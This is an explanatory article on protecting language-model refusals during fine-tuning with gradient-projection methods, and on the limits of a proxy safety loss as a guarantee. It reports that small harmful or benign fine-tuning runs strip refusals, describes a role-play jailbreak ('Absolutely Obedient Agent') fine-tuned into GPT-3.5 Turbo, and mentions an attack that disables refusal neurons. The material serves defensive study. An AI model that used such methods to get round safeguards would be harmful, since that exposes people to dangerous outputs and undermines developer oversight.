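# Does protecting a safety loss during fine-tuning protect a language model's safety behaviour?

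## What is being protected, and what is it meant to stand for?

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing language model on a smaller dataset, usually to make it better at one job, such as answering customers or writing database queries. Before releasing chat models, developers train them to refuse harmful requests, but fine-tuning often weakens this behaviour, sometimes even when the new data contains nothing harmful. Researchers have responded with methods that compute a *safety loss* at each training step and adjust the step so that this loss does not rise. The loss is computed on a fixed list of harmful prompts, each paired with the refusal the model should give. People who use these methods also want the model to refuse harmful requests that are not on the list, even when users work hard to get an answer. A steady loss does not guarantee this, so experiments are needed to find out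 how closely the two are related. Most experiments so far use open models with about 2 to 9 billion parameters (the numerical weights that training adjusts), and their results may not hold for the largest commercial systems.

### How a chat model learns to refuse

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one) given the text so far, and produces an answer by choosing one token at a time. Developers first train it to predict a huge body of text. This produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives and does not yet reliably refuse harmful requests.

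Refusal training comes afterwards. In supervised fine-tuning, developers give the model harmful prompts with written refusals and raise the probability of those refusals. In preference training, they supply two answers to one prompt and raise the probability of the better one relative to the worse. Both answers can come from the model itself. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), a project on multilingual safety training, samples the model's answers to harmful prompts. When the answers to a prompt include both a refusal and an unsafe completion, the two form a pair, with the refusal as the preferred answer and the unsafe completion as the rejected one. Many developers add a stage of reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers and a checking program or a second model rewards the good ones.

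Safety data can be a small part of the data used in fine-tuning. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of models with a public training recipe, lists about 2.27 million supervised prompts for its 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, of which about 90,000 come from safety datasets. In the preference stage, about 12,000 of 200,000 examples are safety data.

Post-training as a whole still has a large effect. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, tested the released stages of Olmo 3 7B on the harmful requests in SORRY-Bench, a public benchmark, and used another model to label the answers. The base model gave unsafe answers to 39.0% of the requests. In the ordinary chat version, the rate fell to 3.0% after the supervised stage, rose during preference training, and then fell only partway back during reinforcement learning,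 to 3.9% in the final model. On a second benchmark, the rate was 4.8% after the supervised stage and 9.8% in the final model. So refusals can weaken somewhat during the developer's own training, before any customer fine-tunes the model.

### What fine-tuning does to refusals

Two measures recur in this research. A *harmful score* measures how harmful a model's answers to a set of test prompts are, on a scale that varies between papers: for Yi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SafeGrad*, it is the percentage of answers that a classifier flags as unsafe, while others average grades from 1 to 5. The *attack success rate* is the share of harmful test requests that the model answers harmfully, by the verdict of a stated judge. (How far to trust such judges is a separate problem.)

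*Harmful fine-tuning* uses data that contains harmful requests with compliant answers. *Benign fine-tuning* uses ordinary task data with no harmful examples. The finding that both can weaken refusals goes back to *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023), which tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat. Each model answered 330 harmful instructions that did not overlap with the training data, and GPT-4 graded the answers from 1 to 5. Fine-tuning on ten harmful examples, which cost under $0.20 through OpenAI's service, raised the share of answers with the worst grade from 1.8% to 88.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 50.0% for Llama. One pass over Alpaca, a common dataset of everyday instructions, raised it from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama.

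Newer models have not escaped the problem. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct without any protection and recorded the attack success rate as the number of epochs (passes through the data) grew:

| Fine-tuning data | Before | 5 epochs | 10 epochs | 20 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful requests with answers | 1.5% | 95.5% | 97.6% | 100% |
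| Maths problems (GSM8K) | 1.5% | 7.6% | 9.4% | 14.5% |
| Database queries (SQL) | 1.5% | 28.5% | 36.4% | 45.0% |

Fine-tuning on benign data can have anything from a mild to a severe effect, as the gap between the two benign rows shows. Mathematics data does not always have a mild effect. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports substantial damage from the mathematics dataset GSM8K in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, though less than from harmful data. The effect also occurs in somewhat larger models. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026), one epoch on Dolly, another everyday instruction set, substantially raised the harmfulness of models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters.

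Results for publicly released fine-tunes are more mixed. *Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026) compared Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with eight public relatives. Seven scored lower on safety, by 1 to 17 points out of 100, and one scored 6 points higher. The average is a poor guide to the effects of ordinary fine-tuning, because the 17-point gap is for the base model, which never went through the chat version's safety training, and the panel also includes a model whose refusals were deliberately removed. In a second family, built on Qwen3-1.7B, the average safety score did not fall.

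Benign fine-tuning seems to weaken a model's refusal more than its recognition of harm. In *DataShield*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) examined the internal activations of Llama3-8B-Instruct before and after benign fine-tuning. Afterwards, activations on harmful and harmless prompts still formed clearly separate groups, but those on harmful prompts had moved a good deal further along a direction associated with compliance. This interpretation is based on one model and partly on two-dimensional plots. If it holds more generally, though, it makes sense to protect the probability of refusing.

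### The number that stands in for safety

A *loss* is a number that measures how far a model's output is from a target on given examples. Training makes many small changes to the model's weights to reduce it. Ordinary fine-tuning reduces the average of −log π_θ(*y* | *x*) over the task examples, where θ is the weights and π_θ(*y* | *x*) is the probability the model gives to answer *y* after prompt *x*.

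The *gradient* of a loss, written ∇L(θ), is a list with one entry per weight. Each entry gives the rate at which the loss changes as that weight increases. Subtracting a small multiple of the gradient therefore lowers the loss, and one plain training step is

θ_new = θ − η ∇L_task(θ),

where η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. Nothing in this formula refers to refusals. If a change that helps with SQL also makes refusals less likely, the step makes that change anyway.

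To put refusals into the calculation, a developer needs a loss for them. Take a *protected set* of *n* harmful prompts *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ, each with a target refusal *r*ᵢ. The *proxy safety loss* is the average negative log-likelihood of those refusals:

L_safe(θ) = −(1/*n*) Σᵢ log π_θ(*r*ᵢ | *x*ᵢ).

The model writes one token at a time, so the log-probability of a refusal is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, each given the prompt and the refusal's earlier tokens. In a loss that sums negative log-probabilities over refusals, a refusal with probability 0.90 adds about 0.11 (using natural logarithms), and one with probability 0.01 adds about 4.6.

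Protected sets are often small. Yi and colleagues use 100 examples, and they replace the target refusals with a *KL loss*, which penalises the fine-tuned model's output probabilities for diverging from the original model's on the same prompts. Whether the loss uses target refusals or KL divergence, it has a gradient, which protection methods use to alter the task step before applying it.

### Where the loss and the behaviour come apart

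*Safety behaviour* is what the model does when it receives harmful requests, including ones no one measured during training. It can change while the loss stays the same. Suppose, as an invented example, that the protected set contains "Write an email that tricks people into giving up their bank password", with the target "I can't help with that." The model gives this refusal a probability of 0.90 both before and after protected fine-tuning. A user then types "Draft a notice from a bank's security team asking customers to confirm their login details at this link", and the fine-tuned model, unlike the original, writes the notice. The loss is still computed correctly, but it has no term for the second request.

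Models can be sensitive to wording in this way even without further fine-tuning. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) reports an example from OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model with refusal training. The model answered fully when a request for hazardous technical details was phrased as a dry engineering question, but refused when the same details were requested more openly as instructions. To address this, OpenAI trained GPT-5 with a reward for answers that are both safe and helpful, so a safe reply may give general guidance without the dangerous detail. A model that replaces a flat refusal with such guidance may be just as safe, yet its loss on the old refusal sentence goes up, which complicates using that loss as a proxy for safety.

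A model can also have a low loss and still be useless. If it answered every prompt with "I can't help with that", its loss on that target would be nearly perfect. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) counts both *over-refusal*, which means refusing harmless requests, and failure to refuse harmful ones as forms of safety drift.

Because the safety loss is an average, it can improve even when the model becomes much less likely to give the target refusal to one of the protected prompts. Suppose each of 100 target refusals starts at probability 0.90, for an average loss of 0.105. If 99 of them rise to 0.95 and one falls to 0.01, the loss drops to 0.097.

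The measure is still useful, because a falling probability of refusal on a hundred harmful prompts is an early warning and takes little compute to calculate. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Offset Learning*, are about as cautious with it as they should be. They compute the loss on a single fixed sentence, "I can't fulfill that request.", but they call the resulting likelihood only a proxy and also count refusals in generated answers.

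### Three gaps

The most obvious gap is harmful requests outside the protected set. Such a *held-out request* may share the protected requests' source and categories of harm, or it may differ in both. Success on similar requests is weaker evidence that the protection extends beyond the set than success on different ones. Yi and colleagues, for instance, draw both their protected examples and their test prompts from versions of one dataset, BeaverTails. The choice of categories could also matter a good deal. Qi and colleagues found that benign fine-tuning weakened refusals unevenly, with malware, economic harm, fraud and political campaigning consistently among the more vulnerable categories. If a protected set contained few prompts from those categories, the loss on it could stay steady while refusals in those categories weakened.

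Users can also make the same request in a different form. A *jailbreak* is a prompt written to make a model answer a harmful request it would otherwise refuse, for example by presenting it as part of a role-play. Qi and colleagues showed that fine-tuning can remove resistance to such prompts. When they told the original GPT-3.5 Turbo that it was now an "Absolutely Obedient Agent", none of its answers to harmful instructions got the worst grade for harm. After they fine-tuned it for ten epochs on ten conversations in that role, none with toxic content, 87.3% of its answers did. A loss computed on plainly worded prompts would not directly measure resistance to jailbreaks.

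The last gap is that protection holds the loss down only during the protected run. If someone later trains the model without protection, that training can raise the loss. *Durability* is how well safety behaviour survives further fine-tuning that the defender does not control, and the loss at the end of the protected run does not directly measure it.

### Who controls the training run

How much the last gap matters depends on who does the training. In a *fine-tuning service*, the customer uploads data and the provider trains the model. *Antibody* (2026), another defence for this setting, assumes that the provider fully controls training and has its own set of harmful prompts paired with refusals. In the version Yi and colleagues describe, the provider also hosts the finished model and delivers its answers, so it is responsible for what the model produces. Such a provider can apply protection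 to every job, test the resulting model and decline to serve it. A customer who wants a second round of training has to go back to the same provider.

With *open weights*, the developer publishes the model's parameters and can no longer control how others train them. Anyone can download them and use whatever loss they like, so a protection method works only for people who choose to use it. It won't stop attackers, who will leave it out, but it could still help the many developers who mean no harm. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, think most of these developers are probably unaware that their fine-tuned model has become less safe. Han and Takahashi point out that organisations also routinely take models that others have fine-tuned from public repositories, without the original recipe or the budget to redo the safety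 training. These organisations can benefit from a protection method only if whoever fine-tuned the model used it.

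## How does gradient protection hold a safety loss steady?

An ordinary training step subtracts η*g* from the weights, where η is the learning rate and *g* is the task gradient ∇L_task. If the step is small, it changes any other loss, such as a safety loss, by about −η(*g* · *s*), where *s* is the gradient of that other loss. The inner product *g* · *s* is calculated by multiplying the two gradients entry by entry and adding up the results. The step lowers both losses if the inner product is positive, but if it is negative, the step lowers the task loss and raises the other one, which researchers call *gradient conflict*. Gradient protection methods alter the step when this happens.

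### Origins in continual and multi-task learning

Continual learning means training one network on a series of tasks without returning to the full data of the earlier ones. Networks trained this way tend to lose their old skills, a problem with the name catastrophic forgetting. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, tackled it by keeping a small store of examples from each old task. Their method, GEM, lets new training lower the loss on a store but tries to stop it from raising that loss. Before each step, GEM computes a gradient *g*ₖ for every earlier task *k* and checks that *g* · *g*ₖ is not negative. If any check fails, it replaces *g* with the nearest vector *g̃* that passes them all:

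minimise ½‖*g* − *g̃*‖² subject to *g̃* · *g*ₖ ≥ 0 for every earlier task *k*.

This is a quadratic program, a standard type of optimisation problem. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato rewrote it so that it has only one unknown per earlier task, however many weights the network has. They tested GEM on small image networks. One test had 20 tasks, each using handwritten digits rotated by a different angle, and the network saw each example once. Average accuracy at the end was 86% with GEM and 53% with ordinary training on the same sequence.

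The method depends on the loss being close to linear over a single step and on the stored examples representing the old task well. The second condition is hard to meet for refusals, where a hundred or so prompts have to represent harmful requests in general.

Lopez-Paz and Ranzato rejected the simpler method of training on the stored and new examples together because the network would overfit to the few stored examples, doing well on them without keeping the wider skill.

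GEM is slow, since every step needs a gradient for every earlier task. Chaudhry, Ranzato and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Lifelong Learning with A-GEM*, replaced the separate limits with a single limit on the average loss over all the stored examples. A-GEM needs only one extra gradient *s*, which it computes on a random batch from the store, and there is no program to solve. When *g* · *s* is negative, the nearest allowed gradient is

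*g̃* = *g* − ((*g* · *s*) / (*s* · *s*)) *s*.

The formula subtracts the part of *g* that lies along *s*. This is called *gradient projection*, and all the safety methods below use some form of it.

A-GEM limits only the average loss across old tasks, so one task can get worse as long as the others make up for it. Similarly, a model can lose one refusal out of a hundred while its average safety loss improves. Chaudhry and colleagues accept that GEM protects better against the worst case, but argue that A-GEM has better average accuracy because GEM can block a step that harms one task slightly and helps the rest. A developer could apply GEM's stricter rule to refusals by setting a separate limit for each category of harm, such as fraud or malware, but this would require computing one extra gradient per category. SafeGrad, SPF and NeuronGuard, the three methods described below, each use a single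 safety gradient instead.

In multi-task learning, unlike continual learning, the network learns all its tasks at once, so there is no old task to protect from a new one. PCGrad, introduced in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* (Yu, Kumar and colleagues, 2020), can therefore change any task's gradient. It compares each task's gradient with the other tasks' gradients in random order. If the first gradient conflicts with another, PCGrad projects away the conflicting part from the first; otherwise it leaves the gradient unchanged. It then combines the corrected gradients. The whole family of methods is also called *gradient surgery*, after the paper's title.

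Yu and colleagues argue that conflicting gradients do damage only when one is also much larger than the other and the loss curves sharply, so that a step helps the dominant task less than expected and hurts the weaker one more. *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021), which proposes a rival method, objects that PCGrad has no clear objective at each step. In practice, PCGrad also depends heavily on the random ordering, which the paper takes as a hint that removing the conflicting part of a gradient may not always be right.

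### SafeGrad

Yi and colleagues brought the projection to the fine-tuning of chat models. SafeGrad uses the same formula as A-GEM, with the protected set of harmful prompts in place of the store of old examples. Each training step goes as follows:

1. Draw a batch of the customer's data and compute the task gradient *g*. Draw a batch from the protected set and compute the safety gradient *s*.
2. Compute the inner product *g* · *s*.
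3. If it is negative, replace *g* with *g*′ = *g* − ((*g* · *s*) / ‖*s*‖²) *s*. Otherwise, let *g*′ = *g*.
4. Update the weights: θ_new = θ − η(*g*′ + ρ*s*), where ρ is a positive number that the developer chooses, 1 by default.

A model with only three weights is enough to show the effect. Let the safety gradient be (1, 0, 0) and the task gradient (−0.5, −1, 2). Only the first weight affects the safety loss, and the loss rises as that weight rises. A plain step subtracts η times the task gradient, so it increases the first weight by 0.5η and raises the safety loss by the same amount. The inner product picks this up:

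(−0.5 × 1) + (−1 × 0) + (2 × 0) = −0.5.

The squared length of the safety gradient is 1, so the projection gives

(−0.5, −1, 2) + 0.5 × (1, 0, 0) = (0, −1, 2).

A step along this projected gradient leaves the first weight unchanged, so the safety loss stays level. The step still lowers the task loss by 5η, slightly less than the plain step would have (about 5.25η).

SafeGrad then adds the safety gradient. With ρ = 1, the final gradient is (1, −1, 2), which lowers the first weight by η and the safety loss with it. SafeGrad therefore both protects the proxy safety loss and trains on it, pushing the loss down at every step, whether or not the gradients conflict. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato avoided this kind of direct training on stored examples for fear of overfitting. A low safety loss at the end of a SafeGrad run could come partly from training on the protected prompts, so it does not prove that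 the customer's data did no damage elsewhere.

Both parts add a multiple of the safety gradient to the task gradient. When the gradients conflict, the projection adds *c* times the safety gradient, where *c* = −(*g* · *s*) / ‖*s*‖² is positive. The final gradient is then *g* + (ρ + *c*)*s*, the same gradient a developer would get by training on the task loss plus (ρ + *c*) times the safety loss, with *c* recalculated at each step. The projection therefore automatically gives the safety loss more weight when the gradients conflict. In the example, *c* is 0.5, so the weight rises from 1 to 1.5.

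Yi and colleagues measured the cosine similarity of the task and safety gradients, which is their inner product divided by the product of their lengths and runs from −1 to 1. It was 0.02 when the customer's data contained no harmful examples, −0.05 when a quarter of the examples were harmful and −0.16 when all of them were. At −0.16, the projection removes a component 16% as long as the task gradient, and what remains still has 98.7% of the original length. Conflicts may be stronger at particular steps, but these figures suggest that the projection leaves a gradient computed on harmful examples nearly unchanged, and that a good share of the protection comes from the added safety training. Yi and colleagues varied ρ between 0.5 and 100, and task accuracy fell by about one point at the top of the range. They did not test ρ at zero, so their results do not show what the projection would achieve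 alone.

The KL version of SafeGrad has no safety gradient to project against until fine-tuning has changed the model slightly. At the start, the model is identical to the reference copy, so the KL loss is at its minimum of zero and its gradient is also zero.

### Safety-Preserving Fine-tuning

Zhang and colleagues' Safety-Preserving Fine-tuning (SPF) uses a protected set of one example, which pairs the prompt "How can I bypass safety checks?" with the target answer "Sorry, I can't help you. Please follow security guidelines." At each step, SPF computes the gradient of the loss on this refusal and uses its inner product with the task gradient to check whether the two conflict. If they don't, SPF takes the plain fine-tuning step.

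When there is a conflict, SPF makes a broader cut than SafeGrad does. A network keeps most of its weights in matrices, so the gradient for each block of weights is a matrix as well. A singular value decomposition splits a matrix into a sum of simple patterns, from the strongest to the weakest, each of which combines one column direction with one row direction. The truncated version keeps only the *k* strongest. SPF decomposes the safety gradient in this way, collects the *k* column directions in a matrix *U*ₖ, and replaces the task gradient *G* with

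*G*′ = *G* − *U*ₖ*U*ₖᵀ*G*.

This removes the components along those *k* directions from every column of the task gradient. SPF then updates the weights with *G*′ alone, without adding a safety gradient, so it never trains on its safety example. The safety loss goes down only when the task gradient happens to lower it.

A 2 × 2 weight matrix shows how SPF differs from SafeGrad. Suppose the safety gradient has a 1 in the top left corner and zeros elsewhere, and the task gradient has the rows (−0.5, 3) and (−1, 2). SafeGrad's projection changes only the top left entry and gives (0, 3) and (−1, 2). SPF with *k* = 1 removes everything along the safety gradient's column direction, which here is the whole top row, and gives (0, 0) and (−1, 2). SPF therefore removes the 3, even though it had no first-order effect on this safety loss.

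A broad cut makes sense if the directions matter more than the exact gradient of one example, and Zhang and colleagues offer two measurements in support. They compared the main directions from a single safety example with those from a full batch in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and found overlaps above 0.8, where 1 is complete overlap. They also found that safety gradients are concentrated in fewer directions than task gradients. The ten strongest directions held 85% of the safety gradient's squared size in the Llama model, against 45% for mathematics and 35% for code. They recommend a *k* of 10 to 20, because mathematics accuracy dropped noticeably at 100 or more. With a *k* this small, the cut leaves out the weaker part of the safety gradient, so the inner product with the full safety gradient may not be exactly zero.

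Zhang and colleagues derive that SPF slows the task's convergence only slightly, by a factor of *r*/(*r* − *k*), where *r* is the number of rows in a block. For a block with 4,000 rows and *k* = 10, the slowdown is about 0.25%. The derivation assumes that the safety directions are random with respect to the task gradient, but in their own measurements the two conflict more often than not, so the factor is best treated as a rough guide.

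### NeuronGuard

*NeuronGuard* (Gao, Quan et al., 2026) is also designed to defend against an attacker who obtains the finished model and switches off the neurons that its refusals depend on. Its safety loss has three parts. The first is an ordinary refusal loss with a fixed target sentence. The second is the same loss computed with the model's most safety-relevant neurons set to zero, which forces other neurons to learn to refuse. The third is a KL term that keeps the model's outputs with and without those neurons close. NeuronGuard identifies the safety-relevant neurons again every 200 steps because they change during training.

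The gradient of this combined loss then meets the task gradient. If the two conflict, NeuronGuard chooses at random which of them to correct, projects that one, leaves the other alone and adds them together. When it corrects the task gradient, the update has the same form as SafeGrad's with ρ = 1. When it corrects the safety gradient, the protection runs the other way. With the three-weight example from before, the corrected safety gradient is

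(1, 0, 0) + (0.5 / 5.25) × (−0.5, −1, 2) ≈ (0.95, −0.10, 0.19),

and the sum is about (0.45, −1.10, 2.19). The first entry is still positive, so the safety loss falls, though less than half as fast as under SafeGrad. If the task gradient were ten times as large, the first entry of the sum would be about −4.05 and the safety loss would rise. On such steps NeuronGuard protects the task loss at the expense of safety.

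Gao and colleagues chose this so that neither objective would always take priority. They also considered projecting both gradients at once, as PCGrad does, but worried that this would shrink the update unnecessarily. They tested that variant and three others, each without a part of the method, and report that all four led to either more successful attacks or lower task accuracy.

All of these projections act only when gradients conflict, and the studies disagree about how often that happens with harmless data. Yi and colleagues' figure of 0.02 suggests hardly any conflict. Zhang and colleagues found that the similarity for mathematics and code stayed near zero and often fell below it, and Gao and colleagues saw conflicts in a large fraction of steps on SST2, a dataset of film-review sentences labelled as positive or negative. The studies used different models and safety losses, which may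 explain much of the gap. An overall figure near zero could also include many small conflicts that cancel out. If benign fine-tuning produces no conflicts, SPF is the same as plain fine-tuning, and SafeGrad only adds some safety training to it.

### Mixing and alternating

Two simpler methods also use safety examples during fine-tuning but never compare gradients. The simpler of the two mixes the examples into the rest of the data. Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) found in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* that adding 3% safety examples (a few hundred demonstrations) when fine-tuning models such as LLaMA to follow instructions made them substantially safer. Later papers call this method SafeInstr or SafeTune and treat it as a defence for fine-tuning services.

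In a mixed batch, safety examples influence the combined gradient roughly in proportion to their share of the batch. At a 3% share, the gradients from the three-weight example combine to (−0.455, −0.97, 1.94), and the safety loss rises almost as fast as it does without any safety data. The share would have to exceed a third before the loss stopped rising. In real training, a smaller share may be enough, because the safety gradient usually grows as refusals weaken and may come to balance the fine-tuning gradient. The point where they balance depends on the data, but the developer has to choose the share in advance. Bianchi and colleagues found that too large a share made models refuse safe prompts that merely looked like unsafe ones.

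The other method, described in *Lisa* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024), alternates between a number of training steps on safety data and a number on the customer's data. The safety loss can rise during the customer steps, and the next safety steps have to bring it back down, so the result depends on how the steps are divided. With 10% harmful data, simple alternation gave a harmful score of 46.0 (on a scale from 0 to 100) when each cycle had 500 steps of each kind. With only 100 safety steps out of 1,000, the score was 48.4, close to the 51.6 for no safety steps.

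Huang and colleagues attributed the weakness to drift during long turns on one dataset, when the weights move towards a model that fits only that dataset. Lisa therefore adds a penalty proportional to the squared distance between the current weights and the weights at the last switch. This lowered the harmful score by up to 6.54 points compared with alternation alone. The penalty limits how far the weights can move in any direction during a turn, whereas a projection blocks certain directions without limiting distance.

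The table applies several of the update rules to the same two gradients, (1, 0, 0) for safety and (−0.5, −1, 2) for the task. For SPF, it treats the three weights as a single column. A customer's turn in Lisa starts with an update like the one in the first row, because the penalty has no effect until the weights have moved.

| Method | Gradient used for the step | Safety loss |
|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | (−0.5, −1, 2) | rises by 0.5η |
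| 3% safety examples in the data | (−0.455, −0.97, 1.94) | rises by 0.455η |
| A-GEM, or SPF with *k* = 1 | (0, −1, 2) | stays level |
| SafeGrad with ρ = 1 | (1, −1, 2) | falls by η |
| NeuronGuard, correcting the safety gradient | (0.45, −1.10, 2.19) | falls by 0.45η |

These changes hold for one very small step and for the measured loss only.

### Computing cost

A service provider has to pay for protection again with every job. Yi and colleagues measured the cost of a 1,000-step run in gigabyte-hours, which multiply the GPU memory in use by the time it is in use:

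| Method | GB-hours | Compared with plain |
|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 7.32 | 1.0× |
| SafeGrad with a refusal loss | 14.43 | 2.0× |
| Lisa | 18.31 | 2.5× |
| SafeGrad with a KL loss | 27.71 | 3.8× |

The doubling for the refusal loss is roughly what one would expect, since each step needs a second gradient. The KL loss also needs a forward pass through the original model at each step. Yi and colleagues suggest using the refusal loss when computing power is limited, although it protected less well in their tests.

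SPF seems to need much less compute. Zhang and colleagues report that a run took 1.61 GPU-hours with SPF and 1.26 without protection, an increase of 28%. Each step processes 64 task examples and only one safety example, so the extra gradient should take little compute, and much of the increase probably comes from the decomposition. In the same comparison, mixing in safety data took 1.66 GPU-hours and Lisa took 1.52.

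Lisa thus needs two and a half times the resources of plain fine-tuning in one study and only a fifth more in the other. Part of the reason may be that GPU-hours don't measure memory, and Lisa keeps a copy of the weights from the last switch. The models, datasets and batch sizes also differ, so merging the two sets of figures into one ranking would be unwise. For NeuronGuard, Gao and colleagues say only that its running time is of the same order of magnitude as that of undefended fine-tuning, and that running the finished model adds no overhead.

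The methods also need different amounts of safety data. SPF needs one example, SafeGrad needs 100, and NeuronGuard needs 750 harmful and 750 harmless prompts. Even for the largest of these sets, a provider pays for collection only once and can spread the cost over all its customers.

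## What does a steady safety loss guarantee about behaviour it does not measure?

The *target loss* is the model's loss on harmful requests outside the protected set. We assume that, like the safety loss, it is the average negative log-likelihood of refusals. Both losses depend on the same weights, and the gradient of the target loss with respect to those weights is *t*. The developer never computes the target loss, but every training step can raise or lower it.

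### A single small step

A plain step along the task gradient *g* changes the target loss by about −η(*g* · *t*). If *g* conflicts with the safety gradient *s*, projection replaces it with *g*′ = *g* + *cs*, where *c* is positive and just large enough to remove the conflict. The change in the target loss becomes

−η(*g*′ · *t*) = −η(*g* · *t*) − η*c*(*s* · *t*).

The first term on the right is the change from a plain step, and the second is the effect of the projection. Compared with a plain step, projection leaves the target loss lower if the inner product of *s* and *t* is positive, unchanged if it is zero, and higher if it is negative.

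Doing better than a plain step is a weak guarantee, because the target loss can still rise. It stays level or falls only if *g*′ · *t* is zero or more, meaning that the remaining task step doesn't conflict with the target gradient. We can split *t* into a part along *s* and a remainder *r* at right angles to it. Because the projected gradient has no component along *s*, *g*′ · *t* equals *g* · *r*. Projection therefore stops the task step from raising the target loss through the part of *t* along *s*, but the step can still raise it through *r*.

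In the three-weight example, the safety gradient was (1, 0, 0) and the task gradient (−0.5, −1, 2). Let the target gradient be (0.6, 0.8, 0) and the step size 0.1:

| Gradient used for the step | Change in safety loss | Change in target loss |
|---|---|---|
| Plain: (−0.5, −1, 2) | +0.05 | +0.11 |
| Projected: (0, −1, 2) | 0 | +0.08 |
| Projected, plus the safety gradient with weight 1: (1, −1, 2) | −0.10 | +0.02 |

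Projection keeps the safety loss level and adding the safety gradient lowers it, but the target loss rises in both cases. A developer who monitors only the safety loss would miss this rise. The weight on the safety gradient would have to reach 1.33 to hold the target loss steady, and the developer can't calculate that weight without knowing the target gradient.

The safety and target gradients here have a cosine similarity of 0.6, which leaves a remainder 80% as long as the target gradient. Even at a cosine similarity of 0.9, the remainder would be 44% as long. Finding out how similar the gradients of different harmful requests are in real models requires experiments.

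The inner product could also be negative. With a target gradient of (−0.6, 0.8, 0), the target loss rises by 0.05 after a plain step, 0.08 after projection and 0.14 with the safety gradient added. Something like this may happen if the unmeasured behaviour is answering harmless requests, which the model could start to refuse.

On some steps, projection does nothing. If the task gradient were (0.5, −1, 2), it would agree with the safety gradient, so A-GEM and SPF would take the plain step. The safety loss would fall by 0.05 and the target loss would rise by 0.05. SafeGrad would still add its safety gradient, which here would be just enough to lower the target loss, by 0.01.

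SPF's broader cut extends the first-order guarantee to some losses that nobody measured. In the 2 × 2 example, it set the top row of the task gradient to zero, so to first order the step cannot change any loss that depends only on the two weights in that row. More generally, when SPF makes a cut, it protects every loss whose gradient has all its columns within the *k* directions it removes. It also blocks any improvement the task would have made along those directions.

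### An experiment with general abilities

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, use the same argument in reverse to keep safety training from damaging a model's general abilities, a side effect known as the alignment tax. Their method computes gradients on small sets of general data, one set per ability, and removes from each safety gradient the part that lies in the space spanned by these general gradients. They prove that the resulting direction lowers the safety loss fastest among all directions that leave the general losses unchanged to first order. They caution that this is "a local first-order statement about the chosen reference losses", and that other abilities may still suffer.

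One of their experiments shows what happens to an ability that the projection leaves out. They gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct preference training on safety data while protecting a gradient from helpfulness data, one from truthfulness data, or both. SimpleQA tests short factual answers, and HHH tests whether a model is helpful, honest and harmless (higher is better on both):

| Protected during safety training | SimpleQA | HHH |
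|---|---|---|
| Original model, before safety training | 3.33 | 88.77 |
| Nothing | 1.57 | 87.52 |
| Helpfulness | 1.94 | 88.74 |
| Truthfulness | 3.17 | 87.54 |
| Both, as separate directions | 3.35 | 90.68 |

Protecting truthfulness restored most of the lost factual accuracy but did not improve HHH. Protecting helpfulness restored HHH but only a little of the factual accuracy. The first-order formula predicts this when two gradients have little in common. The HHH differences are small enough that some could be noise, and two harmful requests probably have more in common than two general abilities do. Still, the experiment shows that a projection can protect one behaviour as intended and barely help another.

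### Many small steps

The first-order formula ignores the way gradients change as the weights move. Zhang and colleagues take this into account in their Theorem 2, which limits how far the safety loss can drift under SPF. It assumes that the loss is smooth, meaning that moving the weights by a distance *d* changes the safety gradient by at most β*d* for some constant β. A projected step then satisfies

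L_safe(θ_new) − L_safe(θ) ≤ (βη² / 2) ‖*g*′‖².

The projected gradient is at right angles to the safety gradient, so a step along it does not change the safety loss to first order. The remaining change comes from curvature and shrinks with the square of the step size.

Suppose the smoothness constant is 10, the step size is 0.01 and the projected gradient always has length 1. Each step can raise the safety loss by at most 10 × 0.0001 / 2 = 0.0005, so 1,000 steps can raise it by up to 0.5. If a single refusal starts at probability 0.90, raising its loss by 0.5 lowers that probability to about 0.55. Halving the step size and taking twice as many steps covers the same total distance but halves the limit to 0.25. These are worst cases, and the real loss could rise less or fall.

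The theorem limits the increase only in the loss on SPF's own safety example, the question about bypassing safety checks. It does not limit the increase in the target loss, because that loss's first-order term does not vanish. In the three-weight example with a step size of 0.01, the projected step raises the target loss by 0.008. With a smoothness constant of 10, curvature could add at most 0.0025 to the protected loss in the same step. Smaller steps don't prevent the target loss from rising, because a first-order rise depends on the total distance covered, however many steps it takes.

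### Where practice departs from the theorem

Zhang and colleagues' proof assumes an "ideal" projector that removes the whole safety gradient, but SPF removes only the strongest directions. With the top ten removed, the leftover is between 32% and 39% as long as the original gradient in the three models they tested. If the leftover conflicts with the remaining task gradient, the first-order term is no longer zero. In the worked case above, if the safety gradient has length 1, the leftover has length 0.39, and the leftover's cosine with the task gradient is −0.05, the safety loss would rise by about 0.2 over 1,000 steps. Taking smaller steps over the same distance would not reduce this increase. The leftover may be smaller in practice, because the gradient from one short example can't contain more independent directions than the text has tokens.

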